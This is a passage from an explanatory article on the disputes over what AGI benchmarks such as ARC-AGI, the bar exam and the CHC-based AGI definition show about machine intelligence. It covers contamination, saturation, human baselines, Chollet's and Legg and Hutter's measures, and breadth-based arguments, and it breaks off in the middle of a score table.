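# What Counts as Evidence of Machine Intelligence: The Disputes over AGI Benchmarks

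## Benchmarks, scores and the step from a score to intelligence

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks cover a single skill, such as naming the object in a photograph or repairing faulty software. A few are designed to measure how close AI has come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the breadth of human cognitive ability. AI systems keep passing these tests, and each time researchers disagree about what passing proves.

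The release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 set off a disagreement of this kind. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, had tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, obtained with different supporting software. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he closed the briefing by welcoming them to the "AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize drew a narrower conclusion from the same figures. OpenAI's launch page quoted his remark that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but in his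 own post that day he wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

### How a benchmark works

The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a classic benchmark into four parts: a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. A program has to name the digit, its score is the share it gets right, and current methods reach about 99.87%. The format goes back to the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had funded projects that made grand promises about machine intelligence, and had trouble telling whether anyone was making progress. So it began to set concrete problems and check the answers on data the contestants had not seen, which let it measure progress without arguing about general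 intelligence.

A modern language model has been trained on a large part of the public internet, among other data, before it is tested. It also needs a harness, the software that determines its tools, its memory and how it manages its context (the text it can take into account at one time). The two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from different harnesses.

Training data taken from the internet may include test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model may be recalling an answer that it appears to work out. Developers can search for overlaps between the training data and the test, as OpenAI did for the benchmarks in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Test organisers can also keep a hidden test set of unpublished tasks, as ARC Prize did with the games it used for Astra.

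A percentage score means little without a comparison, which for claims about intelligence is usually a human baseline, the score people get on the same test. That baseline depends heavily on who takes the test and under what conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who should get the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine. Common practice falls well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and finds that 49 give a human baseline and only one states a time limit for the people who took the test.

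After some years a benchmark usually reaches saturation, the state in which leading systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. On a test of 1,000 items where the best model scores 97% and the fifth best 95%, the index is about 0.85. With scores of 95% and 75%, it is less than 0.01. Of the 60 language benchmarks the paper examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Hidden test sets made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had one. Akhtar and colleagues do not regard saturation as bad in itself. It can mean that models have mastered the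 task or only that the test has become too coarse to show their remaining differences, and the index does not distinguish between these cases.

### The chain from a score to AGI

Hardly anyone runs a benchmark just to learn how a model does on those particular items. An argument that starts from a score and ends at AGI has to take four steps:

1. From the score to this kind of task: the system did well on these items, so it would do well on further items of the same kind.
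2. From this kind of task to new tasks: it would also do well on tasks that differ from those in the test.
3. From new tasks to general intelligence: it handles enough different tasks, or handles them in such a way, that it has a general ability.
4. From general intelligence to AGI: that ability reaches the threshold at which the name AGI applies.

Statistics can justify the step from a test score to performance on new items of the same kind. Suppose a system f answers n test items, where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its right answer, and ℓ measures the error on one item. The test gives the average error, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), which is used to estimate the expected error on new items, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. Freiesleben and Zezulka name three conditions that together justify this estimate: the test items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of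 them. Contamination violates the first condition. A research community also violates it, though more mildly, when it spends years adjusting its methods to one test.

No comparable formula covers the step to new tasks, because nobody has a random sample of all the tasks there are, so the evidence has to come from experiments. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was computer vision's main measure of progress in the 2010s. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set using the original procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed intact. On other image collections, scores also dropped sharply while the ranking remained stable. Rankings can evidently hold on new data even when scores do not, which is useful to engineers who want to pick the better model. It is less useful to anyone who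 wants to know whether a machine has reached a human level, since that claim depends on the absolute score.

The step from benchmark scores to general intelligence depends on what "general intelligence" means. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) distinguish two meanings that people tend to confuse. The term can mean that a system performs well on average across a wide range of tasks, or that it has an inner property, intelligence, that explains its performance. Dhar and colleagues would keep only the first meaning. Someone who agrees with them can infer general intelligence from enough successes on enough tasks, but someone who believes in the inner property needs further evidence, perhaps about how the system arrives at its answers.

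Following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such steps to the spans of a bridge, because the whole inference can fail if one step does. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that even if one study supports a step C₁ and another supports a step C₂, there may be no support for C₁ followed by C₂. The studies may have used the same word, such as "reasoning", for different systems, tasks and conditions.

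### A worked example: the bar exam

In 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states require new lawyers to take. The company put this at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-4 is long out of date, but few results show the chain so clearly.

The first problem was the human baseline. Eric Martínez re-analysed GPT-4's bar exam result by comparing the same answers with different groups of people. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which summarises his findings, GPT-4 ranked at the 68th percentile among people who took the July exam and at the 45th among qualified attorneys. On the written parts alone, it ranked at the 15th percentile among qualified attorneys.

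Inferring from the score that GPT-4 can do this kind of task, though, requires assuming only that it would do about as well on another bar exam. It does not require a percentile, which compares the model with other test-takers. The assumption was plausible but hard for outsiders to confirm. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that the model had passed once, that no one had replicated the experiment, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the training data.

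The inference from an exam score fails at the step to new tasks, here the work of a lawyer. An exam for people can leave out a great deal because candidates have usually spent years at law school, and examiners can assume that someone who spots the legal issue in a written question can also look up a case and listen to a client. They cannot assume this of a language model. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) notes that the bar exam is a closed-book test for people but in effect an open-book test for a model trained on large collections of legal text. It also notes that the exam mainly tests general legal knowledge and the ability to spot issues, whereas practice requires strategic judgment and dealing with clients. A pocket calculator is the extreme case. Nobody expects it to be good at other mathematics because it can multiply eight-digit numbers instantly, although a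 child who could do the same probably would be.

Vendors advertised some legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements), but Reynolds reports that Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries when they tested such tools. Reynolds also gives a hypothetical example, with invented numbers, of a law firm that tries out an AI assistant and has its lawyers check the memos it writes. After the check, 1 in 200 memos on termination clauses still has a serious defect, compared with 18 in 200 memos on reasonable notice. Both topics fall under employment law, so a firm that measured only the memos on termination clauses and assumed the result applied to employment law in general would badly underestimate the defects in memos on reasonable notice.

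GPT-4's successors may well be able to do much of a lawyer's work. The way to find out is to give them that work and check the results, and once somebody has done that, the exam score adds little evidence.

### What a test measures, and what "AGI" means

The bar exam case is an example of a general problem with what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for construct validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank the models in a similar order, and each should agree less closely with a test of knowledge. But capability tests with different labels often agreed about as closely as those with the same label. The rankings on one test of social bias even matched those on reasoning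 tests more closely than those on other bias tests. The labels may be imprecise, or models may differ mainly in one broad ability that raises all their scores together. Correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue that part of the problem is that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test, with little or no attempt to write down exactly what the concept covers.

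Several groups have written definitions of AGI, and the definitions conflict. ARC Prize defines it by learning efficiency, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A 2025 proposal by 33 authors defines it by breadth, as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's founding charter refers to economically valuable work. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorted the definitions into five families, plus a position that gives no yes-or-no answer. He then tested one claim against all of them: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family that counts task performance. It failed under three others, and the economic family could not settle it without data on whether machines were replacing workers. Aguilera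 Briones did the sorting and scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may have changed some of the verdicts since.

Two people can therefore fully accept the 99.9% and still disagree about AGI. Brockman seems to have felt this difficulty too. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him at the launch briefing calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

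### The parties and their views

Benchmark creators, such as ARC Prize and its co-founder François Chollet, design the tests and often publish the first interpretation of a result. AI companies build the models and announce the scores, and some also pay for tests or write their own. Cognitive scientists contribute methods for finding out how a person, an animal or a machine solves a problem. Philosophers examine the reasoning that leads from a score to a claim, and measurement researchers apply the standards of psychology and the social sciences to the tests. Members of the same profession often disagree, so the five views that follow cut across these groups.

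Chollet holds that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills, so only tasks that a system could not have prepared for are good evidence of it. Others would call a system generally intelligent if it did well across most of what people can do, however it acquired the ability. Some cognitive scientists insist that it matters how a system produces its answers, since a shortcut can give right answers without the ability the test was designed to measure. Some critics of benchmarking deny that scores on any fixed set of tasks could support a claim of generality. Others would judge a system by the real jobs it completes and the previously unsolved problems it solves, rather than by tests.

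## The view that intelligence is efficient learning of new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a known task, however high, does not show that a machine is intelligent, and that researchers should instead measure how efficiently the machine gains new skills. A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because they must have learned the game, but a chess program may have got its skill in a very different way.

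### How a developer can buy skill

Chollet describes two ways of giving a machine skill without making it better at unfamiliar tasks. One is to build in the knowledge a task requires. For example, an engineer can work out how to solve a type of IQ test question and write the solution as a program. The program will then answer questions of that type, but the intelligence came from the engineer.

The other way is to supply training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has met together with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and gives the response stored with it. This program can barely generalize, yet with unlimited data it could master any video game. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were not very different. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth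 of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to win within days. The system could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet asks for tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. If the developers know the tasks in advance, they can prepare the system for each one, so testing it on many tasks does not help.

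### The formula

Chollet turns this into a formula. In simplified form it is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × D / (P + E) ]

Here w is the value the evaluator places on reaching a certain level of skill at the task. To define the other terms, let S be the shortest computer program that performs the task at that level.

- P stands for priors: the share of S that the system already contains before it starts training on the task.
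- E stands for experience: the relevant, new information that the system receives during training, as a proportion of the length of S. If a system fails to absorb something, the same information counts again the next time it appears.
- D stands for generalization difficulty: the share of S that would still be missing if one had both the untrained system and the shortest program that gets every training example right.

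D, the least intuitive of these, is higher the more the right program differs from the simplest one that fits the training examples. Suppose a system has to label numbers as true or false, and it learns in training that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but this rule mislabels −0.1, which should be true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one would label it correctly.

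An example with invented numbers shows how the formula separates two systems of equal skill. Let S be 1,000 bits long, and let both systems start with 200 of those bits, so that P = 0.2. Both see the same 100 training examples, D is 0.5 for both, and both end up able to do the task. The quick learner has absorbed everything useful after ten examples, which gave it 300 bits, so its E is 0.3. The slow learner needs all 100 examples. It keeps missing information that later examples have to supply again, and its total comes to 1,800 bits, so its E is 1.8. With w set to 1, the scores are:

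- quick learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0
- slow learner: 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25

The two would score the same on a test of skill, and so would a third system whose developer had typed in the solution. For the third system, P is 1 and D is 0, so it scores 0 on Chollet's measure.

Chollet's full formula also averages over the different ways training might go, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower score. He wanted his definition of intelligence to help researchers decide what to build and what to test, and did not present it as the one true definition.

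### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Twelve years earlier, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had proposed a measure that makes no reference to human beings. They started from dozens of existing definitions, which they condensed into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program. An environment μ is any game, problem or situation that a computer could simulate and that gives the agent rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

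The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each additional bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose simplicity because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial can fit the same four numbers and continue with 58, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test.

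Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score on this measure because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment but fails in nearly all others, including very simple ones. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter thus agree with Chollet that excellence at one game is not general intelligence.

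Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks should count. He rejects a single absolute scale because he thinks intelligence always relates to some range of tasks and that human intelligence is quite specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, for example, but bad at finding the longest one. He would therefore measure machines on the kinds of tasks that people can learn. Legg and Hutter consider it a strength that their measure is not based on human intelligence, and they accept that a person might not score especially high on it.

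*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the preference for simplicity known as Occam's razor. Chollet's example with the three numbers supports this objection, since the simplest rule that fitted the past predicted the next case poorly.

Neither formula can be used directly as a test, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Legg and Veness tried to avoid this problem by approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Chollet designed a set of puzzles instead.

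### The ARC puzzles

A task in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, each showing an input and the correct output. In one task, the inputs contain a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and in the outputs the line continues until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. The test-taker gets no written instructions and has to work out the rule from the pairs, then apply it to a new input by drawing the output grid from scratch and choosing its size. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and ARC Prize now allows two.

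The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of assumptions about the world that people have at birth or acquire very early. Chollet took the idea from a theory associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Core knowledge includes the assumptions that objects hold together and continue to exist, and that some of them are agents with goals, along with a sense of small numbers and basic geometry. A puzzle may require someone to count shapes or notice that one lies inside another, but not to read a word or know what an arrow means. This restriction is meant to keep P, the priors in the formula, roughly equal for people and machines. Chollet admitted that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, and that his puzzles might not capture it correctly.

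To stop developers from preparing for particular tasks, Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 tasks private. ARC Prize now uses a fully private set for its competitions and a "semi-private" set for commercial models, whose owners could in principle see the tasks when their servers process them. Even with a private set, each score reveals a little information that entrants could use to adjust their programs. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARC-AGI-2* that entrants in four competitions received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks.

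The foundation's design rule is "easy for humans, hard for AI". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* argues that because the human mind is the only proven example of general intelligence, tasks that people find easy and machines find hard should show what machines still lack. If designers choose tasks partly because current systems fail them, a low score at launch is partly a result of that choice. How quickly scores rise afterwards, and by what means, is more informative.

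For ARC-AGI-2, "easy for humans" means that at least two members of the public solved each task. Individual attempts succeeded about 75% of the time, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the average test-taker's score at 60%. The human score of 100% often shown beside machines' scores is that of a panel of people, not a typical person.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but changed the puzzles, mainly because brute force worked too well on the old ones. In the first competition, in 2020, the entries together had solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by searching through huge numbers of possible programs. Chollet and colleagues made the new tasks harder to search by combining several rules in each. In one, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. In others, each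 step depends on the result of the previous one, or the grid contains symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer from the examples. They also looked for pairs of tasks that a single program could probably solve, and removed the overlap. People took an average of 2.7 minutes per task, whereas they had solved many of the older ones almost at once.

### Whether the test counts what a system already knows

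An ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, and its calculation doesn't include priors (P) or experience (E). All test-takers get the same few example pairs, which controls for experience within the task, but the score reflects efficiency only if they also start with similar priors.

Large language models start with more knowledge than the test assumes because of pretraining, their initial training on vast amounts of data. In Chollet's formula, a system's priors are everything useful for the task that it contains at the outset, including what it has kept from pretraining. In 2019 he advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Taken literally, this advice would exclude nearly all the models that ARC Prize now tests.

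A reasonable defence is that the formula counts only relevant information, so a model that knows a lot of French history gains almost nothing in P for a puzzle about coloured squares. Results on the test partly support this, since general knowledge alone evidently did not solve the puzzles. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold, while the best ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed around 34%. Scores rose sharply only when systems began to adapt during the test, for instance by reasoning at length or by training briefly on the example pairs. Chollet (2025) therefore says in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining has plateaued on "true generalization".

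A developer can give a model knowledge of similar puzzles by having it invent new tasks in the ARC format, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the solutions and repeating the process millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that such training can greatly reduce or even remove the need to adapt during the test. The foundation believes that leading models have had this advantage on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. But Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say they cannot tell how much it helped. Without that figure, nobody can work out from a leading model's score how efficiently it learns.

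CompressARC is a small program with 76,000 adjustable parameters, a tiny number by current standards, and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, while the best large models solve more than 90%. The order might be different under Chollet's formula, because CompressARC starts with much less prior knowledge. But its design includes some of its developers' knowledge about grids, which also counts as priors, and no one has measured the priors of either kind of system.

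*PotARCin* (2026) uses "skill acquisition" more narrowly, to mean only the step from the example pairs to the rule, leaving out earlier training. In that sense ARC does test learning, but only how well a system learns within a single puzzle after all its training. A system could do this well even if its earlier training was enormously inefficient. *PotARCin* also examines whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases, which the original scoring does not check.

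Chollet suggested a more direct test in 2019. The test-taker would ask for examples, propose answers and receive feedback until it could reliably solve the task, and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to this because it counts the moves a player takes in an unfamiliar game, but it too leaves out the training a system had before the game.

Aguilera Briones raises a different worry, that this approach may tie AGI so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the test measures only aptitude for such puzzles. This objection is stronger against the test than against the definition, because Chollet's formula averages over whatever range of tasks one chooses and does not require coloured grids.

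### Whether efficiency belongs to intelligence at all

Even a perfect test of learning efficiency would not persuade people who think efficiency is irrelevant to intelligence. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued that current AI systems are generally intelligent. They consider the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. They reply, in a passage a reader quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who reached it in a year.

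The two masters are equally skilled at chess, and nothing in Chollet's argument conflicts with that. Chollet would want to know which of them would learn a game new to both more quickly, and the first one's ten years are some evidence about that. The example shows that skill does not depend on how fast someone acquired it, but it supports the conclusion about intelligence only for those who already think intelligence is a matter of what a system can do.

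Elisa Freschi, the reader who quoted the passage, objected that the gap between a child and a language model is too large for the comparison. She thought the most likely explanation was that a baby recognizes patterns, whereas the model relies on the sheer quantity of data. Another commenter, David Duffy, accepted that children learn from far less data but questioned whether this made the two kinds of learning incomparable. The amount of data gives some reason to suspect a different process, but it does not show what that process is or that it leads to worse results.

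Legg and Hutter also deny that efficiency is part of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This example concerns the efficient use of computing resources, which Chollet's main formula also leaves out. He mentions computation, time and energy only as possible additions. The two sides are closer on learning from data. Legg and Hutter point out that their measure favours agents that learn quickly, since these start collecting rewards sooner.

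The main difference between Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's is how they treat knowledge that a system has from the start. A gigantic table could list a good response to every situation in a vast range of environments. Legg and Hutter say that they do not care how such a system works, and that it is intelligent if its score is high enough. On Chollet's measure, the table would score close to zero because it has nothing left to learn.

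Which answer is better depends partly on why someone is assessing the system. Someone who wants a job done today has no reason to mark a system down for already having the answer. For predicting how it will handle a task nobody foresaw, how efficiently it learns is important evidence, and its existing skills may be misleading. This makes Chollet's measure useful, but doesn't show that it captures everything people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes roughly this position, doubting that the everyday notion reduces to efficient learning but accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence.

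### What a high score shows, according to the test's makers

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program able to solve ARC at a human level could probably learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this claim "highly speculative" and compared it with the hopes researchers once had for chess. One of the weaknesses he listed in the test was that nobody had studied whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else.

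ARC Prize has since made a bolder claim, describing ARC-AGI as "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". It can point to the jump in ARC-AGI-1 scores in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they later turned out to be very useful for programming. This was a success for the test, but a single episode falls well short of the statistical studies Chollet had asked for.

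The foundation does not treat a high score on any one version of the benchmark as proof of AGI. It sees progress on the first two versions as evidence that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge, but says their reasoning still depends on how well their training covered the subject. It would call a system AGI only if it learned as efficiently as people do. It rejects the definition based on economically valuable work because that definition measures skill rather than learning efficiency.

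Chollet's practical criterion, given in December 2024, is that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In January 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that AGI had not arrived by this standard. When an AI system passes one version of the test, researchers therefore look for new tasks, and only repeated failure to find any would count as evidence of AGI.

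This criterion does not quite match the definition behind it, because it considers which tasks are hard for a machine but not how much training the machine needed. A system trained so broadly that nobody could find an easy task it failed would meet the criterion, even if it had learned very inefficiently. The two agree only if no amount of training can cover everything people find easy, so that a system has to learn efficiently to handle the rest. In 2019 Chollet supported that assumption with the example of self-driving cars, where 30 million training situations had not been enough for a neural network to learn to drive by imitation alone. The networks he had in mind could not adapt to a new task while working on it, but later reasoning models can.

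## The view that broad performance is enough

Many researchers would call even a very inefficient learner generally intelligent if it could do enough kinds of things well. In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that language models already met this standard. A few months earlier, another group that also judged intelligence by breadth had scored the leading model on each ability separately and put it a little over halfway to general intelligence.

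### The argument from behaviour

Chen and his co-authors, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, work at the University of California San Diego, in fields ranging from philosophy to machine learning. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argue that any precise threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognize clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

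Chen and colleagues think machines should be judged the way people judge each other. People infer that someone understands something from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside that person's head. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence accumulates. Their conclusion, as Chen put it to Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the university, is that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, calls this kind of reasoning an inference to the best explanation, in which intelligence is supposed to account for the behaviour better than anything else would. He thinks the inference fails for today's computers, partly because a huge look-up table could in principle produce the same answers.

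The commentary sorts the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson reports:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues held that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels, and they did not require the third because very few people reach it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, which makes the third level look closer. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman had linked to AGI, only formalized and verified it. Anyone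 who argues from breadth has to show that a single system has all the required abilities.

Chen and colleagues also remark that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide. That is true, but people have a good reason to do so. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) cites the finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, so we can infer a lot about a stranger's other abilities from a short conversation. The same inference can fail badly for a machine, as the bar exam showed. The commentary partly avoids this problem by drawing on several fields instead of one exam, but a system can show most of the abilities in its first two tiers through text alone.

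### Agency, embodiment and false statements

Critics often argue that language models are not intelligent because they have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues agree that the models lack such goals, and write that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they hold that autonomy matters for moral responsibility and is not part of intelligence. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

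Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, found this much too hasty. He wrote that it is at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively. The oracle makes it easy to imagine something intelligent without goals, but it does not refute Conner's position, because he and the four authors disagree about whether such a thing would be *generally* intelligent.

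Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence needs a body. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Conner answers that, on the usual argument for embodiment, a system needs feedback from an environment to which it has to adapt, not a human body. Hawking, an embodied person with goals of his own, had plenty of such feedback. Conner is right about the argument, but it may not exclude current systems. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again gets feedback from an environment, even though that environment is digital.

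The commentary treats false statements more briefly, arguing that models make things up less often than they used to and that people also have false memories and biases, which they often assert with confidence. Elisa Freschi objected that models' mistakes are quite different from people's because they come from picking the wrong statistical association. Another reader added that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own answers are shaky, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Unpredictable errors are a serious problem for anyone who relies on a model, but they are a weaker objection to its intelligence unless general intelligence requires knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Some researchers who have listed the abilities that general intelligence requires include this one.

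### The claims of 2023

Breadth is an old standard for machine intelligence. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The first widely discussed claim that a language model was approaching AGI came in March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had early access to GPT-4 and described it as an early and still incomplete version of an AGI.

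Their method was mostly informal. Because GPT-4 might have seen any published benchmark during training, they made up unusual tasks and examined its responses. They asked it, for instance, to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The paper conceded that this approach was subjective and might not meet the usual standards of scientific evaluation. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that outsiders could not check the claims properly, since OpenAI had not disclosed what the model was trained on. Invented tasks are a sensible way to find abilities that a fixed test would miss, but they are much less useful for establishing how general those abilities are, because a collection of striking successes gives no success rate.

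Later that year the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the language models of the day already had the key property of generality, and that later systems would only be better at it. The models could discuss a huge range of topics, work in several languages, handle more than text and pick up a task from a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could be programmed for almost any calculation.

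Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replied that generality is not enough. A model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is general without being good. The paper, from Google DeepMind, therefore rates systems on two scales. Generality is either narrow or general, and performance rises through five levels above "No AI". The lowest three are:

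- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, so Morris and colleagues classed them as "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, came closest to what most people meant by "AGI".

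Under this scheme, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right that the models were general, and disagreed with other researchers mainly about how good a general system must be to count as AGI. "Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for writing English is people fluent in English, and for organic chemistry it is presumably people who know organic chemistry. Oddly, this means that hardly any human being is as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Chen and colleagues set a considerably lower standard by comparing models with individual people.

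### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such judgments with a number in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...", and they took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this map of human abilities over more than a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it to some extent.

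The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025, were:

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
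| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding a list, a sound or a scene in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
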